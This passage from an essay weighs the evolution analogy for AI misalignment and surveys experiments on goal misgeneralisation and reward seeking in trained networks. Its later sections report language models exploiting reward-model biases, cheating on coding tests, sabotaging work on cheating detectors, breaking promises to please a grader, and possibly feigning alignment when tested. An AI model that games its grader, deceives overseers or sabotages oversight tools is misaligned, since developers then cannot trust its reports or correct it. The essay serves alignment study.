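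Childhood cues cannot explain this, because the child does not yet exist. The couple have an explicit idea of biological parenthood and choose a costly treatment because they expect it to achieve that. Their choice comes closer to pursuing fitness than any other common human behaviour.

Even so, their other choices differ from those of someone who wants more gene copies. Most couples stop treatment after one or two children, though a third would add as much to their fitness as the first. When treatment fails, many turn to donors. A child conceived with sperm from the man's full brother would be related to him by one quarter, while a stranger's child would be unrelated to him. Some couples do ask a brother, but many prefer a stranger, partly to avoid family complications. Women also carry pregnancies from donated eggs, giving months of their bodies' resources to a child who inherits none of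 their genes.

Parents do not seem to love children conceived with donated eggs or sperm any less. The psychologist Susan Golombok and her colleagues have followed British families with such children from infancy to adulthood, and found family relationships broadly as good as in families that conceived without help. People who want a genetic child may partly want a child who resembles them, a child who belongs to both partners, or what other families have. Once a child arrives, the parents mostly care about that particular child, whatever its genes.

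### Children without genomes

Soares agrees that people care about having children and love the ones they have. He says this is compatible with his claim that they do not maximise fitness, since a person can care deeply about something that only partly overlaps with fitness. He expects the overlap to shrink as people move further from the conditions in which they evolved, because two goals that lead to the same actions in ordinary circumstances often lead to very different ones when pursued to extremes. His imaginary children who move into computers are an example of this.

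Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, commented that whether people care about their children's genomes seemed irrelevant. In his view, inclusive fitness is too loosely defined for this test. Human ancestors could never copy themselves into silicon, so their history cannot show whether selection favored copies of DNA or copies of the same information in any material. Turner adds that Soares seems to concede this later in the same post by writing that evolution is not the sort of thing that can want one result or the other.

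Turner is right about silicon children. The history of selection cannot settle a case unlike anything in it, so the thought experiment is not enough to support Soares's argument. Adoption is better evidence because ancestral humans sometimes raised or helped unrelated children. A gene for giving such help when it reduced the helper's own reproduction could not spread through the children's descendants, because they did not carry it. Selection therefore disfavored this help, but people often love and care for unrelated children anyway.

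Someone might extend Turner's argument by counting language, habits and beliefs among the information that parents pass on, so that an adopted child would carry some of it too. Several commenters said that people pursue a mixture of genetic and cultural success. This reasonably describes what some parents hope for, but the discussion is about genetic success, and Hamilton's rule doesn't count the stories a father passes on to an adopted son.

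### How much of the claim survives

The reply does not affect the weakest of the claim's three versions, which is that optimising for something does not guarantee a system that pursues it. Selection optimised human ancestors for leaving copies of their genes, yet their descendants make sacrifices for brothers they know are adopted and stop having children when they could easily raise more.

Yudkowsky's considered view was never the strongest version of the claim, that outer optimisation cannot produce a system that pursues what it was selected for. But he also writes in item 16 that outer optimisation "doesn't produce inner optimization in that direction". If he means that it produces none at all, parents are a counterexample. They use foresight, money and years of effort to keep their children alive, even in cities and hospitals, which did not exist in the environment where humans evolved.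 An account of human motives that covers only sugar and sex leaves out the motives that most closely match the criterion of selection.

The middle version is about what usually happens, and the reply modifies that prediction without reversing it. Humans did end up with proxies, as Yudkowsky would predict, but some proxies stay tied to fitness much better than others when circumstances change. Sexual pleasure stopped leading to births once people had reliable contraception. Parental love still leads to living children, and it diverges from fitness mainly when a child is not genetically the parents' own or when the parents decide they have enough children. Someone who knew only that selection produces proxies could not have predicted which kind humans would get. It is a separate question whether an AI's goal would be good enough if it were as close to the loss as parental love is to fitness.

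## Whether the human case carries over to gradient descent

Premise 3 is that training an AI on a loss function resembles natural selection in the respects that matter. The 2022 essays contain little support for this, but Yudkowsky gives theoretical reasons to expect AI training to have the same result as human evolution. These reasons apply to any process that shapes a system by scoring what it does, so they would hold for AI even if humans had never evolved.

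### Why the result might repeat

In item 16, Yudkowsky expects a limited search to stop at solutions that score well but have the wrong goal. A toy calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a mind has many on-off switches, and a search sets them at random until the mind scores well. A taste for sweet things needs 5 switches set correctly, which happens once in 2⁵ = 32 tries on average. Understanding calories and wanting more of them needs 15, which happens once in 2¹⁵ = 32,768 tries. The search will nearly always find the taste for sweet things first. If both minds score perfectly in training, searching further can't improve the score.

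But the answer depends on the invented switch counts. If the mind already estimates calories for some other purpose, wanting more of them might take only 4 further switches, and the search would usually find that goal first. Gradient descent also follows the slope of the loss instead of trying settings at random. The argument in item 16 therefore depends on which goals training can easily build from its starting point, and Yudkowsky gives no estimate of this for neural networks.

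In items 21 and 22, Yudkowsky builds on his point that training corrects false beliefs but not a goal that fits every training case. He writes that goals have "unbounded degrees of freedom". Many different goals are internally consistent, and a mind could think carefully about any of them and remain content with it. He argues that general intelligence, by contrast, has a fairly simple core that works in any orderly environment, which is how humans reached the Moon even though their ancestors never practised rocketry. He knows of no equally simple core for having the right goals, and he doubts that gradient descent could find one more easily than natural selection could have found "want inclusive reproductive fitness". He concludes that a system's abilities will extend further beyond its training than its good goals will.

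The asymmetry is real, but it supports a weaker conclusion than his. The number of possible goals is a poor guide to which goal a neural network will learn, because networks tend to learn comparatively simple functions out of the enormous number that would fit their training data. This is only partly reassuring, since "do whatever gets high marks" may be simpler than a goal that includes everything people care about.

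Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky's list in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that training an AI to maximise a reward does not generally produce an AI that is motivated to maximise it, and that a sufficiently capable AI could have almost any goal and still do well in training, because a low loss helps it keep its influence over the world. But he considers Yudkowsky's reasoning about behaviour outside training too loose to support several steps of inference. In his view, questions about how networks generalise are subtle and mostly open, and researchers can learn a lot about them in advance. Items 16, 21 and 22 of Yudkowsky's list explain how a mismatch between loss and goal could arise and go unnoticed, but they don't show that it usually would arise, so the forecast still depends on the comparison with evolution.

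Steven Byrnes, who researches AI safety and neuroscience, reviewed the positions on the comparison with human evolution in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (January 2025). Yudkowsky and Soares take humans as evidence that abilities generalise further than alignment. Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace accept the comparison but think humans turned out well by evolution's standard. Quintin Pope and Beren Millidge expect alignment to generalise further than abilities, because people often know what they want long before they know how to get it. Byrnes's example is that he doesn't know how to make a super-plague but firmly opposes making one.

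Byrnes thinks evolution is a good way to show that something can happen, but he agrees with Pope that it is too unlike AI training to support detailed predictions. He is much more worried than Pope about where AI training will lead.

### The concepts ancestors lacked

Selection could only make people want things their brains could in some way represent. Ancestral humans had no concept of gene copies, so they couldn't vary in how much they wanted them, and selection had no such variation to act on. Language models are different. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* points out that Claude Opus 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, can define inclusive genetic fitness very well and list what people would want in an improved dog. Anthropic has also written a document describing the values it wants its models to have, partly to give the models those concepts.

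Pope similarly argues in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that AI systems encounter human values directly during training, whereas human ancestors never encountered the concept of genetic fitness. He adds that selection could not penalise a desire for ice cream before ice cream existed, but developers can penalise unwanted behaviour when they see it.

In the toy calculation, already having the concept would reduce the number of switches the search has to set. The order of events also differs, since humans had their motives long before they had the concept of fitness, while a language model learns many concepts from text before its developers train it to behave as an assistant.

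One reply is that ancestral humans did have a concept close enough to fitness for selection to use, since they could think about grandchildren and count the ones who survived. The number of surviving grandchildren tracks fitness much more closely than sweetness or sexual pleasure does, so selection could have made it people's main aim and left them to work out how to achieve it. Instead, people have a mixture of desires, such as for food, comfort, status and company, which often outweigh any wish for grandchildren. Even people who want grandchildren may not want as many as possible.

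The reply shows that a useful concept can be available without becoming the main goal. But in humans this may have happened for reasons that don't apply to AI training. A hunter who tried to predict how a quarrel would affect his number of grandchildren 30 years later would often have been wrong. He might have had fewer grandchildren than a neighbour who followed his hunger and affection. If so, selection would have worked against the planner even if the desire for descendants was easy to produce. An AI in training often gets its score within minutes or hours, so its reasoning about what will score well can be much more reliable.

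A model that has the right concept may still end up acting on a different one. A language model has a concept of honesty, but it also has concepts of flattery and of what graders like. Christiano thinks an AI will learn a good model of its surroundings more robustly than it will learn a habit such as being nice. Since training data always contain some errors, he expects training to favour systems that predict the process that actually produces the scores.

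*Selective breeding as a better analogy* accepts that a model can understand its developers' intentions without following them. It could memorise their document word for word and still imitate a nasty character from its training text. But the essay argues that further training can connect concepts to behaviour. For instance, some models can recognise when a distressed user has expressed an irrational belief, and they often gently point this out. Sometimes they encourage the belief instead, which the essay blames on developers also training them to please users.

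### Genomes and networks

The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each of which is one of four chemicals. Specifying one of four chemicals takes two bits, so the genome holds at most about 6 billion bits, or roughly 750 megabytes. An adult brain has something like 100 trillion synapses, the connections through which nerve cells signal to one another. Even if the whole genome were devoted to the brain, there would be about 17,000 synapses for every bit.

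A genome therefore cannot list the strength of each connection. It describes how to grow a brain that will learn from experience. The concept of a grandchild probably involves different cells in different people, so it would be hard for a gene to attach a desire to it. Genes can attach a desire to sweetness much more easily, because everyone has the same kinds of taste receptor on the tongue. A commenter on Byrnes's review argues that this is why human drives generalise poorly. In the commenter's view, DNA has room only for drives that respond to simple sensations, and goals that involve concepts should carry over better to new situations.

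The limit is not absolute. If Lieberman and colleagues are right about how people recognise siblings, the genome can build a brain that estimates something as abstract as relatedness, though only from cues that sometimes mislead.

Gradient descent changes a network's connections directly. If the network already represents something, and using that representation more would lower the loss on the current examples, the update strengthens the connections that use it. The developers don't need to know where the representation is, because gradient descent calculates the slope of the loss for every parameter.

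Selection also passes on very little information in each generation. *Selection As Noisy Channel* restates some classic results in population genetics by treating selection as a message that chance partly garbles. In a simple model, the most information that selection can pass on in one generation is about

½ ln(1 + N × V)

where N is the effective size of the breeding population and V is the variance in the logarithm of fitness. The result is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. If N is 10,000 and V is 0.01, the limit is ½ ln(101), which is about 2.3 nats or 3.3 bits. Taking a variant from one in 10,000 copies to all of them requires −ln(1/10,000), or about 9.2 nats, so it would use everything selection could pass on in four generations. This is a rough guide, because the model leaves out complications such as sexual reproduction.

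A language model gets far more information from text. If it gives the correct next word a probability of one eighth, seeing that word provides 3 bits. A million such words provide 3 million bits, and developers can use them all in a single update. The network won't retain all this information, but the upper limit is still nearly a million times higher than in the selection example.

Reinforcement learning narrows this gap. If a system works on a programming task for an hour and then receives only a pass or a fail, the result provides at most one bit, however many parameters the update changes. This weakens the objection from information, because developers use reinforcement learning for much of the training that shapes how AI systems act. However, those systems usually start reinforcement learning with concepts they have already learned from text.

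In item 15, Yudkowsky predicts that readers will explain evolution away by saying "gradient descent has less of an information bottleneck". He answers that such readers give little weight to the one example in which an outer process produced a general intelligence, and great weight to examples in which none did. He advises scepticism towards anyone who ignores the warning from evolution, especially if they don't warn of equally lethal dangers themselves.

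This is a reasonable complaint about people who dismiss the human case, but it doesn't answer the objection. Selection may have failed to make fitness a human goal because the genome had no good way to refer to it, in which case removing that obstacle should change the forecast. Removing it would matter much less if selection failed because proxies are easier to find in any search. A single case cannot show which explanation is right. Since 2022, researchers have been able to study AI systems with very broad abilities, so humans are no longer the only useful evidence.

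### Learning within a lifetime

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope argues that evolution involves two kinds of learning, and that only the learning brains do within a lifetime resembles AI training. Selection then changes the mix of genes slightly, and the next generation starts learning from the beginning. If a brain makes two updates per second and a generation lasts 20 years, as Pope supposes, there are about 1.2 billion brain updates for each step of selection. AI developers do not update a system billions of times, delete it and then make one small change to the code.

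Pope and Alex Turner therefore prefer to compare AI training with what happens inside one person. The brain's reward circuitry responds to events such as eating, injury or praise and strengthens or weakens whatever led to them. As a result, the person gradually comes to value certain things. Byrnes also prefers this comparison and sets it out roughly as follows:

| Humans | Machine learning |
|---|---|
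| Genome | The code that sets up and runs training |
| Learning within a lifetime | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | How the trained system behaves |
| Evolution | At most, an automated search over a few settings in the code |

Pope rejects the usual story that evolution trained humans in one environment and they now act in another, because a child born today learns in the modern environment from the start. If she loves ice cream, it is because her brain has rewarded her for eating it. Pope says ancestral and modern humans are like two separate training runs of the same system on different data, so the differences between them don't show how a trained system behaves when its surroundings change.

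He is right about children, but adults also encounter new things. The United States approved the contraceptive pill in 1960, and within a few years millions of women who had grown up without it were taking it. They were still learning, but they had already grown up, so their case resembles that of an AI that meets new options after most of its training is over.

Pope's account also helps explain how human behaviour could move so far from fitness. Culture lets people pass on some of what they learn. He estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning is passed on, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. Contraception spread across much of the world before selection could respond to it. Developers, by contrast, can change a system's training within days of noticing a problem, though they may not notice it.

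Comparing AI training with learning within a lifetime, rather than with evolution, also doesn't support the idea that a trained system will pursue its reward. Byrnes says he doesn't want to do cocaine right now, even though he knows it would strongly activate his reward circuitry, because he cares about other things. He says any theory of reinforcement learning that predicts otherwise is wrong. Similarly, most parents would refuse a drug that made them permanently happy but indifferent to their children. Turner concludes that billions of people, like evolution, provide known cases of a system failing to adopt the goal it was scored on, because their values differ from their own brains' reward.

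This supports the literal claim that training on a reward doesn't make a system pursue the reward. But it also suggests that, if AI training works in a similar way, developers have some chance of getting a system to value what they reward, even if it doesn't value the reward itself. A person's reward circuitry responds to food, affection and company, and people usually come to care about their meals, families and friends, though hardly anyone came to care about the gene copies that natural selection favoured.

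Some of the human examples are discouraging. Some people become addicted to cocaine and pursue something close to their own reward at the expense of everything else. *Selective breeding as a better analogy* adds that the brain can also reward lying, stealing and hurting people, so a person may learn to enjoy these too. Byrnes thinks that, over many generations, technology lets people satisfy their drives ever more directly, through ice cream, video games, social media and fentanyl, for example. People's strongest values still mostly concern other people, he thinks because social drives are harder to satisfy artificially. He worries that virtual friends may change this.

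### Byrnes's story of a designer

Someone could answer that natural selection failed because it was blind and that an intelligent designer would have done better. Byrnes tests this idea with a story about Ev, a demigod who designed humans 100,000 years ago. She wanted each person to pass on their genes about as well as possible, given how everyone else behaved. She gave people brains that learn, along with drives such as an aversion to pain and a liking for sugar. She tested and adjusted her design in Africa, then left humans alone until 2025.

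When Ev returns, she finds people who care where Jupiter is in the sky and people who cover themselves in tattoos. Some take medicine to suppress the hunger she gave them, and others satisfy their urge to explore by playing video games in their bedrooms. She chose all their drives, but she could not have predicted much of this. Byrnes cares only that she would be surprised, since AI developers may be surprised by their systems for the same reason. He doesn't think it makes sense to ask whether she would be pleased, because she is fictional and many different aims would have led her to the same design.

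Humans surprise Ev because they keep inventing things and so create their own distribution shifts, while other animals might surprise her when the climate changes or a new predator arrives. Byrnes expects an AI to do the same if it can have new ideas, judge which of them make sense and build on the good ones without help. A commenter on his review was more hopeful, because humans received only a few crude drives, whereas language models learn from millions of personal stories, court judgments and philosophy books. Byrnes replied that we cannot tell from models that lack this ability to develop new ideas on their own whether their good behaviour would survive gaining it.

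The story addresses the objection that selection was unintelligent, but it adds no new evidence, because Ev's humans are the real humans with a different history and so behave as real humans do. In the story, Ev also has no way to make people explicitly want genetic fitness, an obstacle that AI developers may be able to remove. Byrnes discusses plans for doing so, such as finding a concept inside an AI and making it the AI's goal, but says only that such plans are "not completely certain to cause human extinction".

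### Selective breeding

No one intervened in human evolution for 100,000 years, while animal breeders inspect every generation and choose the parents of the next. Christiano thinks breeding is a better comparison for AI training than natural selection, because developers can also deliberately shape their systems. He imagines people breeding humans for friendliness and corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction), and expects that the resulting humans would quite likely have both qualities across the current range of human abilities. If the smartest of the friendly humans ran the programme carefully at every stage, he thinks it would plausibly fail only at a level far beyond current human abilities.

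Breeders can predict their progress with the equation

R = h² × S

In the equation R = h²S, R is the change in the average from one generation to the next, S is the difference between the chosen parents' average and the whole group's average, and h² is the heritability, the share of the variation that parents reliably pass on. Suppose people average 50 on a test of friendliness, the chosen parents average 65, and the heritability is 0.3. Then R is 0.3 × 15 = 4.5, so the children should average 54.5. The equation predicts the change in the test score. If the test measures how friendly people seem to an inspector, the programme may produce people who are good at impressing inspectors.

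*Selective breeding as a better analogy* uses dogs as its main example. People bred wolves into animals that have lower stress hormone levels and respond strongly to human faces, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted. Breeders were selecting for good behaviour around humans, so it would be odd to call dogs a failure because they don't try to maximise their genetic fitness. The essay also argues that gradient descent has advantages over breeding. A breeder has to wait for useful variations to appear, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter. A language model can also have a concept of an ideal companion, which a dog's genome lacks.

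The essay also warns that superintelligent dogs might decide that humans were not very good owners and replace them with beings that loved dogs more and played with them all day. Dogs get along well with people partly because they cannot do this, so their good behaviour is little evidence of what they would do with much greater power.

Yudkowsky welcomed Christiano's essay overall, but neither he nor Soares appears to have published a detailed answer to the breeding argument. A MIRI employee, speaking only for himself, replied that selection controls only the traits it tests. For example, tigers are bright orange because their prey cannot easily distinguish orange from green, so a gazelle would not know how visible a tiger is to a human. Breeders start with a familiar animal whose traits vary in familiar ways, but an AI might differ from its developers' expectations in ways that none of their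 tests cover.

This is a good reason for developers to test widely, but it doesn't show that the untested traits will be dangerous. Yudkowsky's list contains a more serious difficulty. In item 10, he argues that developers cannot train an AI by letting it do lethal things and then correcting it, so they have to train it in safe conditions and hope that its good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones. In item 13, he adds that an AI might deliberately look better aligned than it is. Unlike a dog, which does not know what its breeder is selecting for, a capable AI may know what its developers are testing and behave accordingly.

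Christiano disagrees about how sudden the change will be. He doesn't think foreseeable methods of building AI would require one big jump from low to high intelligence, since developers can keep training a system as it gradually becomes more capable. He also thinks researchers can study deceptive behaviour before it becomes dangerous. If he is right, AI development will be more like selective breeding, where breeders inspect each generation, than like natural evolution.

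Byrnes agrees that close supervision would make a big difference, but he doubts that people will be able to keep up with an AI that makes discoveries by itself, because each discovery may give it options that its supervisors have never considered. He thinks testing the AI beforehand would help, but compares it to predicting what a person will value decades from now. He leans towards pessimism but isn't sure. He says history is no guide here, because Ev never tried to make a concept that humans had learned into their permanent goal.

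## What has been found inside trained networks

Researchers routinely rerun the training of neural networks with one condition changed, which nobody can do with human evolution. They can write the reward themselves, train a network on it, move the network to new surroundings and examine its internal states. They can then ask whether the network represents what it was scored on in training, whether it pursues it, and whether it still does so after a distribution shift. The best-known experiments on small networks date from 2021 to 2023, and most of the research on language models and the programs that grade them dates from 2025 and 2026.

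### Agents that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The agents received a reward of 10 for collecting the coin and no other reward. In every training level, the coin was next to a wall at the right-hand end.

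The agents learned to reach the coin reliably. When the researchers tested them on levels with the coin in random places, the agents still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

An agent that only runs to the right will touch many coins by accident, so its success rate means little without a comparison. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper that repeated the experiment, reports that its trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, while a baseline agent collected it in 55.50 per cent. The paper suggests that the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava may explain the difference of 3.63 percentage points. The trained agent did not seek out the coin, and it kept moving to the right after passing it.

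The CoinRun agents learned something other than their reward, even though that reward captures what the programmers wanted and is an exact, written objective, which natural selection lacks.

These experiments don't measure how often this happens, because the researchers deliberately built training levels in which "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins, agents were much more likely to go for the coin in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for an agent to seek coins anywhere.

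Variety in training helped less in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it later went to that corner even when the cheese was somewhere else. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training, the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large.

Another of their games suggests why a proxy can be easier to learn than the reward. The agent had to collect keys and use them to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Langosco and colleagues think it learned to value keys partly because it picked up keys more often than it earned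 rewards.

Sometimes the reward does not determine which behaviour is right. In a second maze, the researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the programmers cared about colour or shape, and nothing in training had distinguished the two.

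The results fit Yudkowsky's prediction that a search will stop at the first goal that scores well, at least when nothing in training penalises that goal. They are weaker evidence about what agents pursue. Langosco and colleagues say their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation, since an agent can appear to follow a goal without doing any search of its own. Reflexes for running right and jumping over obstacles could produce everything the CoinRun agents did.

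### Value networks

The CoinRun agents had two parts. One part, the actor, chose the moves. The other, called the critic or value network, estimated how much reward was still to come. For any screen, the critic's output should be close to the average value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at the following steps, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In these experiments γ was 0.999. If the agent is going to collect the coin on the 100th step, the right estimate is 10 × 0.999⁹⁹, or about 9.1. If it will need 500 steps, the right estimate is about 6.1.

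Training reduces the difference between the estimates of a value network, or critic, and the rewards that follow. The network represents expected reward because its builders trained it to do so. This shows that training can put a representation of reward inside a system, but it is poor evidence about item 16 of Yudkowsky's list, which concerns whether training a system to score well produces such a representation.

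Even this purpose-built representation failed in the new levels. Langosco and colleagues showed the critic 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic had apparently learned to predict reward mainly from the wall that used to be next to the coin.

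The actor had learned something different again. The researchers built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent pursuing a high estimate would have stayed there. The actor reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, even though the actor and critic shared the network's image-processing layers.

The actor could differ from the critic because it does not use the critic's estimates when it chooses a move. The training algorithm uses those estimates to work out which moves turned out better than expected, and adjusts the actor accordingly. Some other systems do use a value network when they act. AlphaZero searches through positions it could reach and favours moves that lead to positions with high estimates. It represents winning and pursues it, although its programmers wrote the search that uses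 the estimates to choose moves. AlphaZero therefore disproves the claim that no trained system can pursue its reward, but it does not show that training alone would have produced the search.

### Gradient steps inside a transformer

Transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, can often learn a task from a few examples in their input without any change to their parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) found in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* that some small transformers do this by carrying out gradient descent themselves.

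In each problem, the researchers gave their transformers N pairs of x and y that all followed the same hidden rule, y = Wx. They also gave one more x, and the network had to supply its y. W was different in every problem, so memorising answers was useless.

A programmer could estimate W by gradient descent. The loss for a guess W is the squared error over the examples:

L(W) = (1/2N) · Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

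One step with learning rate η changes the guess by

ΔW = −(η/N) · Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ) · xᵢ

If the first guess is W = 0, the new guess is (η/N) · Σ yᵢxᵢ. Multiplying this by the final x gives the prediction:

(η/N) · Σ yᵢ · (xᵢ · x)

One attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different places in the input, can calculate this sum exactly. It computes a "query" from the final x, and a "key" and a "value" from each example. It multiplies the query by each key, uses the result as a weight for that example's value, and adds up the weighted values. If the query is x, each key is xᵢ, each value is yᵢ, and the layer scales the total by η/N, its output is the prediction after one gradient step.

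Suppose the examples are x = 1, y = 3 and x = 2, y = 6, so the true W is 3. The final x is 3, so the right answer is 9, and the learning rate is 0.2. One step of gradient descent moves the guess for W from 0 to 0.1 × (3 × 1 + 6 × 2) = 1.5, which gives a prediction of 4.5. The attention layer gets the same prediction without working out W first, by computing 0.1 × (3 × (1 × 3) + 6 × (2 × 3)) = 4.5. The loss on the examples falls from 11.25 to about 2.8. A second layer can take another step, which raises the prediction to 6.75.

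So far this proves only that a transformer *could* work this way. Von Oswald and colleagues also trained single-layer transformers from scratch on problems that each had ten examples, with each x a list of ten numbers. On 10,000 new problems, the trained networks' predictions almost exactly matched the results of one gradient step with a well-chosen learning rate. After a simple rescaling, the learned parameters matched the ones the researchers had worked out by hand.

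*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) later proved that, for this kind of network and problem, the parameters with the lowest possible training loss carry out one gradient step. Both results concern a simplified form of attention. Von Oswald and colleagues found that the match was still good but less close with standard attention, which adds an operation called softmax.

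So training on a squared error produced networks that themselves reduce a squared error. This contradicts the strongest wording in item 16, that outer optimisation does not produce inner optimisation in the same direction. But the two errors are different quantities. The training loss was the error in the prediction for the final x, averaged over many problems. The network's own steps reduce the error on the examples in a single input, which usually improves the final prediction.

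It is also doubtful that these networks pursue anything. The layer calculates the correction that follows from the slope of L(W), but never L(W) itself, and it applies that correction automatically without comparing possible actions. Von Oswald and colleagues call their trained transformers mesa-optimisers, which is reasonable if repeatedly improving a guess counts as optimisation, but this is very different from planning towards a goal.

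The networks' method carried over to new conditions. When inputs were larger than in training, the single-layer network's errors still matched those of gradient descent. Both did badly, because a learning rate suited to small inputs overshoots on large ones.

### Doubts about large language models

Language models learn from ordinary text, little of which consists of pairs that follow a hidden rule. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argue that results from networks trained on such pairs are therefore weak evidence about real language models. They examined LLaMA-7B, a Meta model with about 7 billion parameters. The hand-built recipe would require more than 99.99 per cent of the numbers in the model's key and query matrices to be zero, but far fewer are even close to zero. The recipe also scales its output by η/N, with no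 account of how a model would learn to adjust this factor to the number of examples.

Shen and colleagues then tested whether the order of the examples matters. Gradient descent on a whole batch adds up the errors, so it gives the same result in any order. But LLaMA-7B's answers varied when the researchers gave it the same eight examples in ten different orders. They also found that learning from examples in the input changed the model's outputs differently from training on those examples. They conclude that the equivalence of the two remains "an open hypothesis".

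The argument from order rules out only some kinds of gradient descent. In most language models, each word can draw only on the words before it. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes research suggesting that transformers with this restriction carry out online gradient descent, which takes the examples one at a time. The result can depend on the order of the examples and, according to the survey, is not guaranteed to be the best solution.

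*Learning without training* (2025) still calls implicit gradient descent a prominent hypothesis, but notes that work on standard transformers has largely used inputs of question-and-answer pairs. Even if the hypothesis is true of language models, they would be reducing error on the examples in their input, not the cross-entropy loss on which their developers trained them.

### Training a model to exploit its reward

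Developers often score a language model's answers with a reward model, a second network trained to predict human ratings. Reward models have biases, so some answers get better scores than they deserve. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues deliberately trained a language model to exploit such biases.

Researchers first trained a language model on documents about errors that reward models supposedly make, such as scoring recipes more highly when they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors but not others. The finished model also exploited errors that it had only encountered in the documents. It was therefore using information about what reward models score highly to decide what to write, not just repeating habits that had been rewarded.

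The researchers next asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them about its training or its objective. Three teams discovered the objective, using methods that included searching the training data, testing the model's behaviour and examining its internal states. The experiment shows that a language model can pursue a high score from a reward model, even in ways its training never rewarded. Since the researchers set out to produce this result, the experiment does not measure how often ordinary training would produce it.

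MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, used more realistic training. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a test pass when the program does not work. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic had used for its own models, choosing tasks where cheating was possible.

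The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to do harmful things that had earned it no reward, such as cooperating with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to work on software for detecting this sort of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work about 12 per cent of the time. A model pursuing only its reward would have had no obvious reason to do this.

One of their remedies was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still learned to cheat, but the other harmful behaviour largely disappeared. The same tricks earned the same rewards in both cases, but training produced different motives. As with the simulated forager, the score alone did not determine which motives the system learned.

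### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that tries to please its grader and one that tries to do what its developers intend behave the same way whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tell the two apart by changing what a model believes about its grader. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The paper is a joint project of OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour.

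Telling the model what its grader likes can fail as a test, because a capable model may recognise that it is being tested. One model, for example, sided with users over the grader because it thought graders would reward that choice. The researchers instead trained two copies of each model on thousands of invented documents, such as company memos, news articles and academic papers.

For one copy, the documents described a grader that favours single quotation marks in computer code and company leaders who favour double ones. For the other copy, the preferences were the other way round. The choice has no effect on how the code runs. The researchers then compared how often each copy used single quotation marks:

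gap = rate when the grader favours them − rate when the leaders favour them

If the first copy uses single quotation marks in 80 per cent of its programs and the second in 30 per cent, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of zero, and a model that followed the leaders would have a negative gap. The test needs an opposing party because a helpful model that learned only about the grader might infer that users want single quotation marks too.

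Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models, which they had trained to please a grader, users and OpenAI's leaders respectively. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly suggested that the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader.

They then applied it to four checkpoints (saved stages) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that used reinforcement learning to improve capabilities and included no safety training. On average over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader as the run went on. Its choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and leaders, changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that the later checkpoints had merely become better at absorbing the documents.

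In another test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then faced a task it could complete only with that tool. Some copies had learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and others had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise, with about 300 trials per figure.

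| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's 87 per cent was close to its rate before it learned from any of the documents. It had already been acting as if finishing the task was what counted, and believing that its grader rewards honesty made it keep its word. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying reports, also showed a small difference early in training and a large one later.

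Training that rewarded cheating increased the effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had trained two models on coding tasks until they learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in the grader's favour on one aspect of coding style rose from 33 to 86 points after this training. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15 points.

This experiment comes closer than any other on trained networks to showing that ordinary reinforcement learning can make a system pursue its reward. The researchers invented the graders' preferences, so a model that relied on old habits would have had no reason to switch between kinds of quotation mark. The late o3 checkpoint apparently used its beliefs about the grader to decide what to do, which counts against a confident prediction that training leaves no inner optimisation toward the reward.

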